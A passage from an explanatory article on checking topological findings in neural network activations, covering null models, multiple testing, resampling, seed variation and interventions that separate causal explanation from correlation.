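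The positions of individual features in a feature cloud, and any loop they form, may therefore change with the seed even if the underlying manifold doesn't. It is safer to compare the input clouds that matching groups of features reconstruct, or to use only reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most stable ones. After a little further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

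### Checks and what they rule out

No single check covers all these problems.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each column separately | The shape comes only from the number of points and the range of values in each column | Ordinary correlations between columns produce the shape |
| Generate Gaussian data with the same covariance | Those correlations are enough to produce the shape | The shape comes from some other constraint, such as activations never being negative |
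| Resample the inputs | A few unusual inputs produce the shape | The whole collection is biased |
| Use a second seed | The shape is an accident of one training run | Every run makes the same error |
| Use a second distance | The shape depends on one way of measuring closeness | Both distances respond to the same artefact |
| Predict held-out cases | The link with behaviour is a chance pattern in the cases used to find it | Something else causes both the shape and the behaviour |
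| Intervene | The part of the activations that was changed has no effect on behaviour | The intervention worked by changing something other than the shape |

Shuffling breaks the links between columns while keeping the values in each one. In the rotating-object example, it could pair a response of 1 from neuron A with a response of 1 from neuron B, which puts a point outside the circle. Real activations nearly always differ from shuffled ones because neurons are correlated, so this is an easy test to pass.

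A harder test compares the activations with random points from a Gaussian distribution that has the same average for each column and the same covariance between every two columns. If the activations form a circle, the Gaussian points form a round blob that is densest in the middle, where the circle has a hole. If the loop in the activations lasts longer than the longest loop in each of 99 such sets of random points, the p-value is 0.01.

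Anyone who searches many layers for a loop should apply the same search to the artificial data. With 32 independent layers and a p-value threshold of 0.01, the probability that at least one layer passes by chance is about 27 per cent. The search that used persistent homology to find weekday circles had a similar problem.

The Gaussian test doesn't work for the functional graph of neurons. The graph's distances depend only on correlations, and the Gaussian data have the same correlations, so the artificial barcode will match the real one apart from sampling error. A loop in a functional graph therefore contains no information beyond the correlations between pairs of neurons.

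Another approach avoids simulated data by using a general distribution for noise. *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) proposes such a distribution, and *Beyond Signal and Noise* (2023) describes a test based on a conjecture by Bobrowski and Skraba. They conjecture that the ratio of the scale at which a noise loop ends to the scale at which it starts has the same distribution in all data, after a suitable transformation. A threshold of 0.05 would let through 5 per cent of noise loops, so a barcode with 200 loops needs a stricter threshold of 0.05/200, or 0.00025, per loop. With this correction, essentially no loops pass in small point clouds, so failing the test there is little evidence that a loop is noise.

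### Repeating the analysis

Resampling shows how much a result depends on particular inputs. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* measured the distances between the barcodes of ResNet-18's layers in ten random batches of 1,000 images. The standard deviation across batches was less than 17 per cent of the average. Damrich and colleagues describe cycle matching, a method that scores a single loop from 0 to 1 by how consistently it reappears in resampled data.

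The resampled items should be independent. Tokens from the same document share a subject and a style, so resampling individual tokens can make a result look more stable than it is. Resampling whole documents is a fairer test.

Retraining the SAE with a second seed tests whether the dictionary is responsible for the shape, while retraining the network with a second seed tests whether the shape is peculiar to one network. An untrained network is also a useful comparison. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but the automatically written explanations could still score well. A high-scoring explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

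Having several barcodes per condition also makes it possible to compare conditions statistically. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) treats each barcode as one draw from a distribution and tests whether two groups of barcodes come from the same distribution. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* couldn't use such a test in its final comparison of fine-tuning goals, because it had only one run per goal.

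The effect of changing the distance is harder to interpret than the effect of changing the seed. A loop that appears under only one distance may still be real, because other distances may respond to variation that hides it, such as activation strength in the weekday cone. But trying ten distances and reporting the one with the clearest loop is the same mistake as reporting the best of ten layers.

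### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

A topological summary can predict a network's behaviour without describing its cause. Ballester and colleagues' formula predicted the generalisation gap of networks that weren't used to fit it, but a network's depth affects both its barcode and its gap. Depth could therefore explain why the two are correlated, and changing the barcode might not change the gap.

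Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, uses this distinction to judge claims about neural networks. A topological property explains a behaviour only if the behaviour would have changed had the property been different. Rabiza finds that studies using topological data analysis rarely test this by intervening. In one of his examples, a Mapper graph of a text classifier's predictions, documents about atheism and religion formed scattered, overlapping clusters and were often misclassified. The study suggested that documents in such regions were likely to be misclassified, but it didn't test whether changing the clusters would remove the errors. Rabiza points out that the graph summarises what the model does and has no influence on it.

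A mathematical argument can sometimes replace an experiment. Rabiza discusses a case from Christopher Olah in which one class is a disc and the other is a ring around it. If the activation functions are smooth and always increasing, a network with only two neurons per layer can't separate the classes, however many layers it has. A third neuron lets it lift the disc out of the ring. The shape of the data explains the failure because every network of this kind must fail. Such arguments are much harder to make for large models, where many different mechanisms can produce the same shape.

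Interventions such as the baseball patches, suppressing parcels and steering along the weekday curve are better evidence of causation than correlation is. But they change particular images or directions, and the output may depend on those rather than on the shape.

In the rotating object example, rescaling neuron B can break up the long bar without changing any output, so the bar's length can't be what produces the network's behaviour. A more useful experiment would move the activation for one view to another view's position on the ring, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays. If the network uses the ring, its answer should change to match the new view, while a change of the same size in an unrelated direction should have much less effect.
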